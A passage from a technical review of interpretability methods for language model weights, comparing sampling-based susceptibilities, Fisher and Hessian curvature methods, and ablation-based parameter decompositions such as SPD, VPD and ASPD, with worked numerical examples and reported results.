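For one attention head, let φ(θ) be the increase in average loss when only that head's weights move. Suppose we replace a small fraction h of the data with other data, such as computer code. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ over the cloud changes with h, divided by nβ.

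Measuring it doesn't require a second cloud. Let ΔL(θ) be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old data. The new mixture multiplies the probability of each setting by about 1 − nβhΔL(θ), before rescaling, so settings that do badly on the new data become less likely. Working out the new average of φ gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance over the original cloud. The same formula works for a single token if ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss.

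For example, suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If ΔL for some token is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the same samples, the covariance is positive and χ is about −0.0007. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than on most others, so the head probably helps to predict it. If the ΔL values are in the opposite order, χ is about +0.0007, and the head probably makes the token harder to predict.

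Baker and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise. Starting from θ*, it repeats the update

θ ← θ − ½η(nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)) + noise

where η is the step size, the gradient comes from a small batch of data and the noise has variance η. They ran four chains of updates for each head and averaged the results.

Their test model was a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They applied PCA to the susceptibilities of tokens from many kinds of text. The second component separated the five heads that earlier research had identified as the model's induction circuit from the other 11. This circuit continues repeated sequences, so after "Prior Art" has appeared once, the model predicts "Art" after the next "Prior". The same split appeared in four separately trained models, so it is very unlikely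 to be due to chance.

However, the second component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The first component, which all the heads shared, explained 95% and 99%. Baker and colleagues link it to recognising where words begin and end, but their formula may also contribute to it. In the product of averages that they subtract to get the covariance, the average of ΔL comes from samples in which all the network's weights move, while the other averages come from samples in which only the head's weights move. This mismatch adds a similar pattern across tokens to every head's susceptibilities.

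### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text and computed a vector of 32 susceptibilities for each token, one per part of the network they studied. They removed the pattern common to all the parts, linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few links to tokens outside the group.

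This gave 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, opening brackets in functions such as f(x) are in a different cluster from those in lists of options such as (a). Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a theme that fitted over 90% of their tokens.

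Half of the clusters (259) matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a larger model, Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens sampled from that cluster. This is some evidence that the two methods find similar patterns, but each cluster could match any of about 98,000 features. Many clusters also consist of a single token in a particular context, so a feature that is active on that token in any context could match.

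A more useful test set nβ to zero, which replaced the cloud with random noise because the loss no longer influenced which weight settings were likely. The number of clusters fell to 288, and their average size fell from 976 tokens to 567. The method also stopped separating opening quotation marks from closing ones, as it had originally. The shape of the loss therefore helps the method find groups that it misses with random noise alone.

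Gordon and colleagues found only 241–358 clusters in five larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, even though larger models should have learned more patterns. The original clusters stayed fairly coherent in these models, so the patterns hadn't disappeared. The counts may be low because sampling is harder with more weights, or because distances are noisier when each token has a longer vector.

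### Does sampling add anything to curvature?

The noise experiment shows that the shape of the loss matters, but not that its second derivatives are inadequate. Suppose that the weights vary along one direction with variance s², that the average loss has curvature k and that one token's loss has curvature κ. If both losses are exactly quadratic around θ*, apart from a possible slope in the token's loss, the susceptibility is

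χ = −½k(κ − k)s⁴

Sampling would then be a slow way to estimate a quantity the curvatures already determine. A direction with k = 0 would contribute nothing, however strongly it affected the token.

Sampling can be more accurate than the formula when higher derivatives matter. If the average loss is (ab)² and one token's loss is 3(ab)², both have zero curvature at the origin, so the formula gives zero. But both losses rise when a and b both move away from zero, so their covariance across samples is positive. Sampling also captures asymmetry, such as a loss that rises faster on one side than the other.

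The best evidence so far on whether this happens much in real networks comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026). They studied Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training. They estimated learning coefficients instead of susceptibilities, but both are estimated by sampling weights near the trained ones. For each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks, they compared the real change in predictions with the change the Fisher matrix predicts. The inputs were strings of nested brackets, which the model had to close in the right order.

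If each weight moves by a random amount proportional to r, the average KL divergence is approximately

r²A + r⁴B

where A comes from the Fisher matrix and B from higher derivatives. When the weights moved by about 2.5% of their typical size, the Fisher prediction was typically within 0.04% of the true value. Some of the samples allowed more movement along flat directions than along steep ones, which should make higher derivatives easier to detect. But the correction to the learning coefficient was still only about 0.03%.

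These measurements stayed in a region where the model's predictions hardly changed, but the usual Langevin sampling leaves that region. Ji and colleagues found that, even with standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the predictions. At that distance the sampler captures more than curvature, but the extra part mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model and didn't identify which heads mattered for the task.

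This weakens the case for sampling, since most of what it adds seems to come from models that no longer behave like the trained one. The clusters in Pythia-14M could still be useful, but a fair test would compare them with clusters based on the Fisher matrix instead of plain noise. The new evidence also comes from only one model and one artificial task. Higher derivatives may matter more when several parts of the network move together, as a and b do. Ji and colleagues found weak signs of this in pairs of heads and MLP blocks. Terms beyond curvature correlated at about 0.15 with the extra effect of removing both parts at once, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

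The comparison with causal effects also had mixed results. During training, changes in a part's total Fisher information tended to accompany changes in the effect of removing that part, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) with changes in the median effect across the model. Total Fisher information is therefore a better indicator of when the model as a whole is changing than of which part is responsible.

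### Settings and compute

The researcher also has to choose many sampling settings, including nβ, γ, the step size, the batch size and the number of samples. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". They used nβ = 30, while Gordon and colleagues used 3 for models with up to 160 million parameters and 10 for the two largest models. The number of clusters had already fallen among the models with nβ = 3, so the change to 10 can't fully explain the decrease.

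Computing susceptibilities requires a separate set of samples for every part of the network. For the model with 3 million parameters, computing the susceptibilities of single tokens at one point in training took about 200 GPU-hours. Gordon and colleagues used 16 to 40 GPUs at a time, for up to five days per model. Baker and colleagues estimate that analysing all the attention heads at one checkpoint costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. By comparison, computing the Jacobians for the Local Interaction Basis on GPT-2 small took about 24 GPU-hours.

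## Removing components instead of nudging them: ablation-based parameter decomposition

The methods described so far choose components by how small changes to the trained weights affect the loss or the output. Even the K-FAC edit, which deletes parts of the weights, uses curvature to choose which parts. In the main alternative approach, researchers split the weights into components that add up to the original weights, then test the components by removing them. A component counts as unused on an input if removing it leaves the output unchanged.

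### The first version still used gradients

Braun and colleagues started this line of work with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which trains a set of components, each a direction in the full parameter space. The components should add up to the network's weights, any one input should require as few of them as possible, and each should be simple, meaning it has low rank and spans few layers.

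For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It adds up the components with the highest estimates, removes the rest, and runs the input through a network that has only the summed weights. Training then moves this partial network's output toward the original's.

APD worked on toy models. In one that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, it found a component for each function. But every component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and Braun and colleagues often had to tune the settings extensively to get the right answer. They suspected the gradients were partly responsible, because gradient estimates become unreliable when, for example, a softmax is saturated.

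### When a nudge and a removal disagree

A unit is saturated when its input is so large that small changes hardly affect its output. Suppose a model has two possible answers and a single weight of 8, and gives the first answer a probability p of 1/(1 + exp(−8)), or 0.9997. If the weight changes by d, the Fisher approximation of the resulting KL divergence is ½ × p(1 − p) × d², which is 0.011 when the weight is removed (d = −8). The true divergence is 0.69, about 64 times as much, because without the weight the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. A method based on local sensitivity would rank this weight near the bottom, even though the prediction depends entirely on it.

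A derivative can also overstate a component's importance when the network has a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of w₁x and w₂x, where x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.99. The derivative of the output is 1 with respect to w₁ and 0 with respect to w₂, so w₁ seems entirely responsible. But removing w₁ lowers the output only from 1 to 0.99, because w₂x is then the larger of the two.

Removing components isn't always a better test than nudging them, because the result depends on which combinations are removed. If two weights are redundant, removing either one alone suggests that neither matters, but removing both reduces the output to zero. Components can also cancel out. If one adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the prediction.

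### Learning what can go, with random masks

Bushnaq and colleagues dropped gradient attributions in stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), mainly because systematic errors in those attributions make APD train the wrong components.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which need far less memory than APD's components. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition. For each subcomponent, a very small network learns to predict a number g from 0 to 1, the subcomponent's causal importance on a given input. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains the resulting network to reproduce the original network's output. A subcomponent with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or be removed entirely, while one with g = 0.95 can shrink by at most 5%. A penalty pushes every g toward zero, so g should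 stay high only where shrinking the subcomponent would change the output.

In the backup example, SPD could set g to 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, and the output would stay at 1 whatever happened to w₂. If it reversed these values, the output would stay between 0.99 and 1. If it set both to 0, the output could fall almost to zero. SPD therefore has to keep one of the weights, but either one preserves the output almost equally well, and a researcher could easily overlook the other.

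On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, which L3D also decomposed, SPD's subcomponents matched the directions of the network's weights almost perfectly. Their lengths were about 99% of the correct values, compared with 89% for APD. L3D can't recover lengths, since its components all have length 1.

The two ablation methods gave different results for the output matrix of the network that computes 100 functions. APD split it into roughly one component per function, whereas SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that are nearly all active on every input, so they behave like a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right and that APD used a badly chosen setting. But they weren't sure of the right answer beforehand, which makes this matrix a weaker test of either method.

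### Searching for the most damaging removals

Random masks will rarely hit on the most damaging combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as it can. This brings gradients back, but only to search for harmful removals. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and it has four requirements:

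- The components add up to the network's weights. A leftover term in each matrix makes this exactly true, and training keeps the term small.
- Any one input needs as few components as possible.
- Every set of components that includes the needed ones gives the original output, so the rest can go in any combination.
- Each component is simple. The pieces have rank one, and an extra penalty on frequent use discourages one piece from serving several unrelated purposes.

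The main test used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents, 9,972 of which were ever used. An average token needed 205 of these, or about 2%. The table shows how well the model predicts text using different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

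| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only about 12% of its training, so the subcomponents that VPD marks as important miss much of what the model learned later, even though 2.94 is close to 2.71.

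The third requirement also holds only up to a point, because the unneeded subcomponents can be removed in most combinations but not all. When the optimiser took 20 steps to find a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It was 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160, whereas guessing uniformly over the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. That seems reasonable, because nearly 9,800 subcomponents are free to vary on a typical token, and an optimiser can line up thousands of tiny errors that would otherwise cancel.

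VPD's subcomponents are much less prone than NPEFF's components to splitting into narrower versions. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different definition of use). VPD penalizes splitting because the masks can turn on several narrow copies together, which makes the matrix's output too large.

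This suggests that the network determines the number of pieces, but the pieces themselves vary more across random seeds than their number does. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report average cosine similarities of only 0.48 and 0.51 between the best-matching directions in decompositions of this model from different seeds.

VPD also found mechanisms that the model uses on almost every input, which L3D might miss. In the model's second attention layer, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens, and each is important on more than 96% of tokens. The pair works across several attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the subcomponents of the layer's query matrix one at a time, and attention to recent tokens fell greatly only when they removed the pair's query subcomponent.

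### Decomposing only what a task uses

Full decomposition takes a lot of compute even for small models. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce this by decomposing only the mechanisms the model uses on a chosen set of inputs and keeping the rest in the leftover term. They also train on ordinary text. Without this text, the components reproduced the chosen outputs, but removing them badly damaged unrelated predictions.

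They applied the method to the same four-layer model to find what it uses to predict CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence on English and other programming languages was 2 or more.

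Vigouroux and Sharkey's best evidence comes from a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Each subcomponent reads from one direction in activation space and writes to another. They chose two pairs of subcomponents specific to these phrases and swapped the directions that each pair writes to. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training never optimised for swapping, and they tried no other pairs, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents do what they appear to do. The swap is also a more specific intervention than any shown with NPEFF or L3D on a language model, though they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy target.

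They also warn that the targeted version may be worse at finding redundant mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, the decomposition can keep one and put the other in the leftover term, which nobody examines.

### Tying weight components to activation features

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which decomposes weights and activations together. They argue that VPD struggles in large models partly because it learns from the model's final output, which is many layers away from most of the weights. ASPD instead learns from the output of the matrix it is decomposing.

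ASPD pairs each rank-one component with one activation feature. An encoder like the one in a sparse autoencoder detects which features are present, and each detected feature switches on its component. The active components must reproduce the matrix's output, and the same features must reconstruct the model's activations. This pairing links what a component does to a property of the input or output that researchers can inspect separately.

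Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. For the intruder test, an AI judge saw four examples on which a component was active and one example from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.2. For the editing test, they removed the components with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how far the damage was confined to that feature, compared with removing random components.

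| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder test, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing test, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing test, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models, although its components were easy to interpret in the four-layer model. It may not scale, or Cao and colleagues may not have found good settings for it. They report that its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, but correcting this didn't change their conclusions.

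It isn't clear how much the pairing with features contributes. Cao and colleagues also tested a transcoder rewritten as a set of weight components. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. On the intruder test, the rewritten transcoder did much worse than ASPD on Gemma (0.29) but about as well on Qwen (0.60). On the editing test, it did better than ASPD on Gemma (4.3) and worse on Qwen (2.5).

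ASPD also gives up much of what distinguishes the ablation methods. Cao and colleagues left out both the requirement that components add up to the weights and the training with random and adversarial removals, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. A researcher can still subtract an ASPD component from the weight matrix, but the matrix may not have contained exactly that much of it. The remaining weights could still carry out part of the same computation.

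### What each approach gains

Derivative methods are easier to apply to a large model. NPEFF needs one matrix per example, calculated at the trained weights, and its components don't have to sum to the network's weights. A researcher can therefore study a few thousand examples of one task without accounting for the rest of the network. Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF on a model about 25 times as large as the one decomposed with VPD.

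Ablation methods take more compute, but they explain the weights themselves. Their components have a definite size as well as a direction, and researchers can measure what the decomposition leaves out by running the model without the leftover part. Ablation methods also test large changes while learning the components, whereas Chrisman and colleagues tried large steps only afterward, on toy models. However, researchers may learn little about the original network from one with many components removed, because the network was not trained to work with those weights.

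Nobody seems to have run an ablation method and either NPEFF or L3D on the same language model. The SPD paper discusses how its method differs from both but doesn't compare them experimentally, and Cao and colleagues cite L3D without testing it. Mayner's experiments come closest, but they compared ways of grouping pieces of weights rather than methods for producing those pieces. VPD's four-layer model would suit a direct test, because it is small enough for NPEFF and already has a published decomposition. Researchers could take the examples with the highest coefficients for an NPEFF component and check whether the model's outputs on them depend on the same VPD subcomponents, and whether its outputs on similar sentences with low coefficients do not.

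## How the methods differ in what they estimate

The derivative methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. On a single input, most of them start from a matrix of the form

JᵀMJ

where J is the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to the weights. M is a much smaller matrix with one row and one column per output, and it sets how much each change in the outputs counts. If a small step d in the weights changes the outputs by u = Jd, the method scores that step as uᵀMu. Two methods applied to the same model and input share J, so any difference in what they measure comes from M.

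### Reading off M

NPEFF uses the per-example Fisher matrix, which already has this form, with

M = Σ p(y)(e(y) − p)(e(y) − p)ᵀ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

G-NPEFF keeps only the term for the model's most likely answer, ŷ, and drops its weight:

M = (e(ŷ) − p)(e(ŷ) − p)ᵀ

L3D compares the model's output f with a reference output r. With squared error, and leaving out the normalisation, the gradient is 2Jᵀ(f − r). Averaging its outer product over the references gives

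M = 4E[(f − r)(f − r)ᵀ] = 4(f − μ)(f − μ)ᵀ + 4Σ

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the model's outputs over the dataset. Σ is the same for every input, so L3D gives weight to output changes that resemble the model's usual variation. With KL divergence, probabilities replace f and r, and the 4 disappears. If r put all its probability on one answer, drawn from the model's prediction for the same input, M would be exactly NPEFF's. L3D never computes this average, because it decomposes each gradient separately. The average only describes which directions tend to have large gradients.

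K-FAC starts from NPEFF's M but averages over inputs and treats each weight matrix separately. Suppose W turns the activations a into Wa, and B is the derivative of the logits with respect to Wa. Changing W by D moves the logits by BDa, so the block for one input is BᵀMB ⊗ aaᵀ. K-FAC approximates the average of this product by a product of averages:

E[BᵀMB] ⊗ E[aaᵀ]

These two factors are the matrices G and A from the K-FAC edit.

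POLCA takes its directions from the full Hessian, averaged over the data. The Hessian's Gauss-Newton part has the same M as NPEFF, but the residual term doesn't fit the common form because it depends on the logits' second derivatives with respect to the parameters.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a step raises B's logit by 1 and lowers C's by 1. The step scores 0.36 under NPEFF's M but only 0.04 under G-NPEFF's, because it mostly moves probability between the two less likely answers. For L3D with KL divergence, suppose half the references equal this prediction and the other half are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The same step then scores 0.125. A step that raised only B's logit, by 1, would score 0.21 under NPEFF's M but zero under L3D, because B's probability is 0.3 in every output.

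| Method | Object | Labels used | Per example or average | Main approximation | Constraint on the components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | Fisher matrix | All answers, weighted by the model's probabilities | Per example | Random combinations of answers, shortened rows | Can overlap; coefficients never negative |
| G-NPEFF | Outer product of one gradient | The model's most likely answer | Per example | One gradient replaces the whole distribution | Same as NPEFF |
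| L3D | Gradient of the divergence from a reference | None | Per pair of inputs | Derivatives at the trained weights predict larger changes | Can overlap; low rank; few active at once |
| K-FAC basis | Fisher matrix for one weight matrix | Sampled from the model | Average | Activations and gradients are independent | Perpendicular; rank one |
| POLCA | Hessian | Labels in the data | Average for the directions, per example for the loss | Estimated curvature for each example | Perpendicular; can span all the weights |

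### Which label to use

The score from a single gradient can vary greatly with the label. In the example above, the step scores 0.04 if the label is A, 0.64 if it is B and 1.44 if it is C. Weighting these scores by the model's probabilities gives the Fisher value, 0.36. The empirical Fisher instead weights them by how often each label occurs in the data. If the true frequencies were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the empirical Fisher value would be 0.78, more than twice the Fisher value.

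Kunstner and colleagues examine a common defence of the empirical Fisher, that it is formally a Gauss-Newton matrix. If p(y) counts as the network's output and −log as the loss, the second derivative of the loss is 1/p(y)², and the Gauss-Newton matrix is ∇p(y)∇p(y)ᵀ/p(y)². This equals the outer product of the gradient of log p(y) with itself. They accept the algebra but point out that this version lacks the usual guarantee of approximating the Hessian. For example, when a regression model fits its data perfectly, all its gradients are zero, so its empirical Fisher is zero, but its Hessian is JᵀJ (for a loss of half the squared error).

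The other defence is that the empirical and true Fisher converge as the model comes to fit the data. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires strong extra assumptions, which practical models are unlikely to meet, and that it applies only near a minimum of the loss. The problem is worse for methods that work one example at a time. The empirical Fisher for one example always has rank one, and the true Fisher usually has a higher rank when there are three or more possible answers, so the two generally can't match however good the model is.

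They worry less about slow training than about researchers who use the empirical Fisher to study networks and draw wrong conclusions. This concern applies directly to interpretability, because a decomposition still produces a list of components when its curvature estimate is bad, so the error is easier to miss than in an optimiser, where it shows up as slower training. Martens also calls the empirical Fisher "considerably less useful" as a curvature matrix.

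Labels from the data are still the right choice for some questions. For example, POLCA measures how the loss on a particular token changed during training, which depends on the token that actually came next. The labels affect POLCA's Hessian only through the residual term, because the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the same for every label.

Sun has since measured the empirical Fisher's error by computing the exact diagonal of the Fisher matrix for six models, on 8,192 examples each, and comparing it with the empirical Fisher and a new random estimator. The error is the absolute difference between the estimated and exact values, divided by the exact value and averaged over all the weights.

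| Task | Answers | Empirical Fisher | Sun's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 3 | 53.9 | 0.16 |
| Spoken commands | 12 | 56.8 | 0.17 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100), two models | 100 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.11 and 0.11 |

The empirical Fisher is nearly as accurate as the alternative on photographs but useless on two of the other tasks. Part of the reason may be that the photograph models had an untrained final layer. They probably spread their probability fairly evenly over 100 equally common classes, so the labels occurred at about the predicted frequencies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the speech model's final layer was untrained too. The large error figures are also hard to interpret, because weights with tiny Fisher values can dominate an average of relative errors,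 and a diagonal gives little information about which directions in weight space are important.

G-NPEFF avoids data labels but still relies on one gradient. Matena and Raffel suggest that this loses little when the model is nearly certain of its answers, but near-certainty makes M close to rank one only if a single alternative holds most of the remaining probability. Sun's bounds imply that the absolute error from replacing M with its best rank-one approximation goes to zero as the prediction becomes certain. However, NPEFF divides every Fisher matrix by its norm, so the relative error matters. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, M has eigenvalues of 0.0294 and 0.0100. G-NPEFF would miss the second completely, though it is about a third of the first.

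### Random combinations or random samples

Like NPEFF, Sun's estimator combines the answers at random, but it uses a single random row. It also combines a whole batch of examples at once, so it estimates the average Fisher matrix instead of one matrix per example.

Sun's error bound therefore also applies to NPEFF if its random combinations use independent signs or normally distributed numbers. With m rows, the standard deviation of each estimated diagonal entry is at most √(2/m) times the true value. Matena and Raffel used eight rows for CLINC150, their task with 151 intents, and 16 for TriviaQA, which gives bounds of 50% and about 35% of the true value, not counting error from the other approximations.

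Sampling answers from the model has no such bound. Suppose a direction affects only one answer, which has a probability of 1%. Eight samples will all miss that answer 92% of the time, so the direction will usually seem to have almost no effect. The rest of the time, the estimate will be far too high. Over all sets of eight samples, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 3.5 times the true value.

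Matena and Raffel's appendix compares the two approaches using equal numbers of samples and random rows. Sampling nearly halved the share of label-only components on CLINC150 and reduced the share of prediction-tuned components on TriviaQA from 27.4% to 18.7%. The other measures were similar. They attribute this to samples often missing the predicted token when the model spreads its probability over many options. For example, if the top token has a probability of 10%, 16 samples miss it about 19% of the time.

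Merullo and colleagues also sample labels from the model, but they average over about 20 million tokens, so the sampling noise is harmless. An answer that one sample misses will turn up in others. The noise matters for NPEFF because each example needs its own matrix.

### Finding eigenvectors of a matrix nobody can store

Software can multiply the Hessian H by a chosen vector v without writing out the matrix. If g is the gradient of the loss, Hv is the gradient of the number gᵀv, so ordinary differentiation is enough to compute it. Kangaslahti and colleagues use these Hessian-vector products to find POLCA's directions.

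Another way is to compare gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

This method suits very large models because it needs only two normal gradient calculations. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) use it on models whose weights are spread over many processors. The step ε has to be small enough for the loss to be nearly quadratic, but if it is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference between the gradients. Granziol and Juarev estimate a typical error of about 0.00001 with 32-bit numbers and 0.01 with a common 16-bit format. On a model with 160 million parameters, steps between 0.0001 and 0.001 gave a clear spectrum with separate large eigenvalues. With steps ten times below or above this range, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

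The Lanczos method uses these products to estimate eigenvalues and eigenvectors. It starts with a random unit vector, multiplies it by H, removes the parts that lie along the two most recent vectors, and rescales what is left to length 1. Repeating these steps builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H.

For example, let H = diag(4, 1) and start with q₁ = (1, 1)/√2. Then Hq₁ = (4, 1)/√2, whose component along q₁ is 2.5. Subtracting that component leaves (1.5, −1.5)/√2, which has length 1.5 and points along q₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The component of Hq₂ along q₂ is also 2.5. The small matrix therefore has 2.5 on its diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the same as those of H. With millions of weights, researchers stop long before the answer is exact. Rounding errors can also make the vectors no longer perpendicular, and the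 method then finds false copies of eigenvalues it already has.

A method can estimate an eigenvalue accurately but get its eigenvector wrong. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 9.9, a vector halfway between their eigenvectors has a curvature of 9.95. A method that returned this vector as the top eigenvector would underestimate the eigenvalue by only 0.5%, but its direction would be off by 45 degrees. This is a bigger problem for POLCA than for studies of the spectrum, because POLCA uses the direction to group tokens.

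The methods differ in which weights they examine as well as in M. NPEFF leaves out the embedding weights, L3D's experiments on real models used one block per model, and Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP matrices. POLCA's 30 directions may mostly describe changes to the output layer, if its Wikipedia model is similar to the language model with 150 million parameters that Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They ran the Lanczos method for much longer than usual and found that the spectrum often splits into a group of large eigenvalues and a long tail. The unembedding layer, which converts activations into logits, dominates the large group, whose size depends on the vocabulary.

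### Curvature between layers

K-FAC ignores interactions between weight matrices, so it treats the Fisher matrix as block-diagonal. Granziol and Juarev tested a milder version of this assumption on the Hessian H, with one block for each transformer layer. They multiplied H by a random vector v and took the part of the result for one layer. They then set v to zero outside that layer and multiplied again. If layers didn't interact, that layer's part of the result would be the same both times.

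| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B on Wikipedia text | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, fine-tuned | 24 | 1.21 | 0.00 |

They conclude that block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically. The Qwen result is credible, but the coding model result has a problem.

The full answer for a layer is the sum of a part from the layer's own weights and a part from the other layers' weights. The two parts depend on independent random numbers, so they are perpendicular on average. The squared relative error and squared cosine similarity should therefore add up to about 1, and the root-mean-square relative error should be at most about 1. The sum of the squares is 0.98 for Qwen and 1.47 for the coding model.

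The average similarity between the two answers was about zero. If a few dominant eigenvectors had pushed the error above 1 by chance for a single random vector, the two answers would instead be nearly parallel or opposite. If two vectors are perpendicular and the relative error is 1.21, the second is about 0.69 times as long as the first. An exact calculation with those lengths would give a typical similarity of about 0.69.

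Independent noise in the two calculations is a better explanation. If both answers were pure noise, the error would be 1.41. If noise caused all of the measured error and affected both calculations equally, it would account for about 47% of the squared length of the full answer. Some noise could have come from dropout (the random removal of activations), because Granziol and Juarev kept the coding model in training mode, which switches on dropout in models that use it. Mixed-precision arithmetic, used in fine-tuning, could also have added noise. The average difference between the two answers was 0.004, below their rough estimate of 0.01 for the error with 16-bit numbers. The coding model's result is therefore weak evidence about how its layers interact.

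For Qwen, interactions with other layers account for about 89% of the squared length. This is partly because, with 28 layers of equal size, 27 in every 28 entries of the Hessian connect different layers. The average squared entry within a layer is still about three times as large as one between layers.

The test is also a poor check of the top eigenvectors, because a random vector mixes all directions together. Suppose one direction inside a single layer has a curvature of 100, and a million directions spread across the layers have a curvature of 1. The first contributes 10,000 to the sum of the squared entries of H, and the rest contribute 1,000,000. The error would be close to 1 for most layers, but the block-diagonal matrix would have exactly the right top eigenvector. A better test would compare the top eigenvectors of the two matrices.

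K-FAC may also do better than these figures suggest because it approximates the Fisher matrix, which has no residual term. In the earlier example with the logit z = ab, the interaction between the two weights came entirely from the residual term, and some of Qwen's interactions could come from it too.

### How much computing each method needs

Matena and Raffel give times for a single graphics processor, which we can use to estimate how long a full analysis would take. On TriviaQA, computing the Fisher matrices for all 133,838 questions would take about 86 hours, and factoring them another 2.4. Computing G-NPEFF's gradients would take about 26 hours. Their sparse autoencoder would need only about two hours, including the time to collect the activations. On SST2, which has two possible answers, the Fisher matrices take only about a quarter longer than the gradients (0.49 seconds per example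 against 0.39), so the full matrix takes the most extra time on the tasks where it adds most.

For the Hessian, each Lanczos step takes about as much computation as two gradient calculations over the data, and the rest of the algorithm adds less than 2%. Granziol and Juarev computed one Hessian-vector product for a model with 32 billion parameters in 22 seconds, using eight processors and a batch of 80 texts. They also ran ten Lanczos steps on a model with about 120 billion parameters. These results show that POLCA's method of choosing directions could scale to large models, but POLCA has to repeat the calculation at every checkpoint. If each eigenvector took 20 steps, the 50 checkpoints in the addition experiment would need 2,000 gradient calculations over the data.

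Using less data may help. Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times as much text hardly changed the spectrum of the 160-million-parameter model. But they compared eigenvalues, and estimating the eigenvectors could require more data.

### Which errors would change the components

Multiplying every M by the same constant, such as the 4 in L3D's formula, doesn't change the components. When there are two possible answers, the choice of label only rescales each example's matrix, and NPEFF divides that scale out.

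The same error can change the result when a method averages over examples. In the network with two weights and two inputs described earlier, the average Fisher matrix is diag(0.125, 0.045), so the first weight has the higher curvature. If the second input has its unlikely label, the empirical Fisher for that input rises from 0.09 to 0.81, and the average becomes diag(0.125, 0.405). The top eigenvector switches from the first weight to the second, even though each example's matrix is wrong only in scale.

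With more than two answers, using a single label can also make a method miss some directions completely. G-NPEFF comes close to this in the three-answer example, with a score of 0.04. Sampling too few answers has a similar effect. Adding more examples won't necessarily correct either error if the method factors each example's matrix separately.

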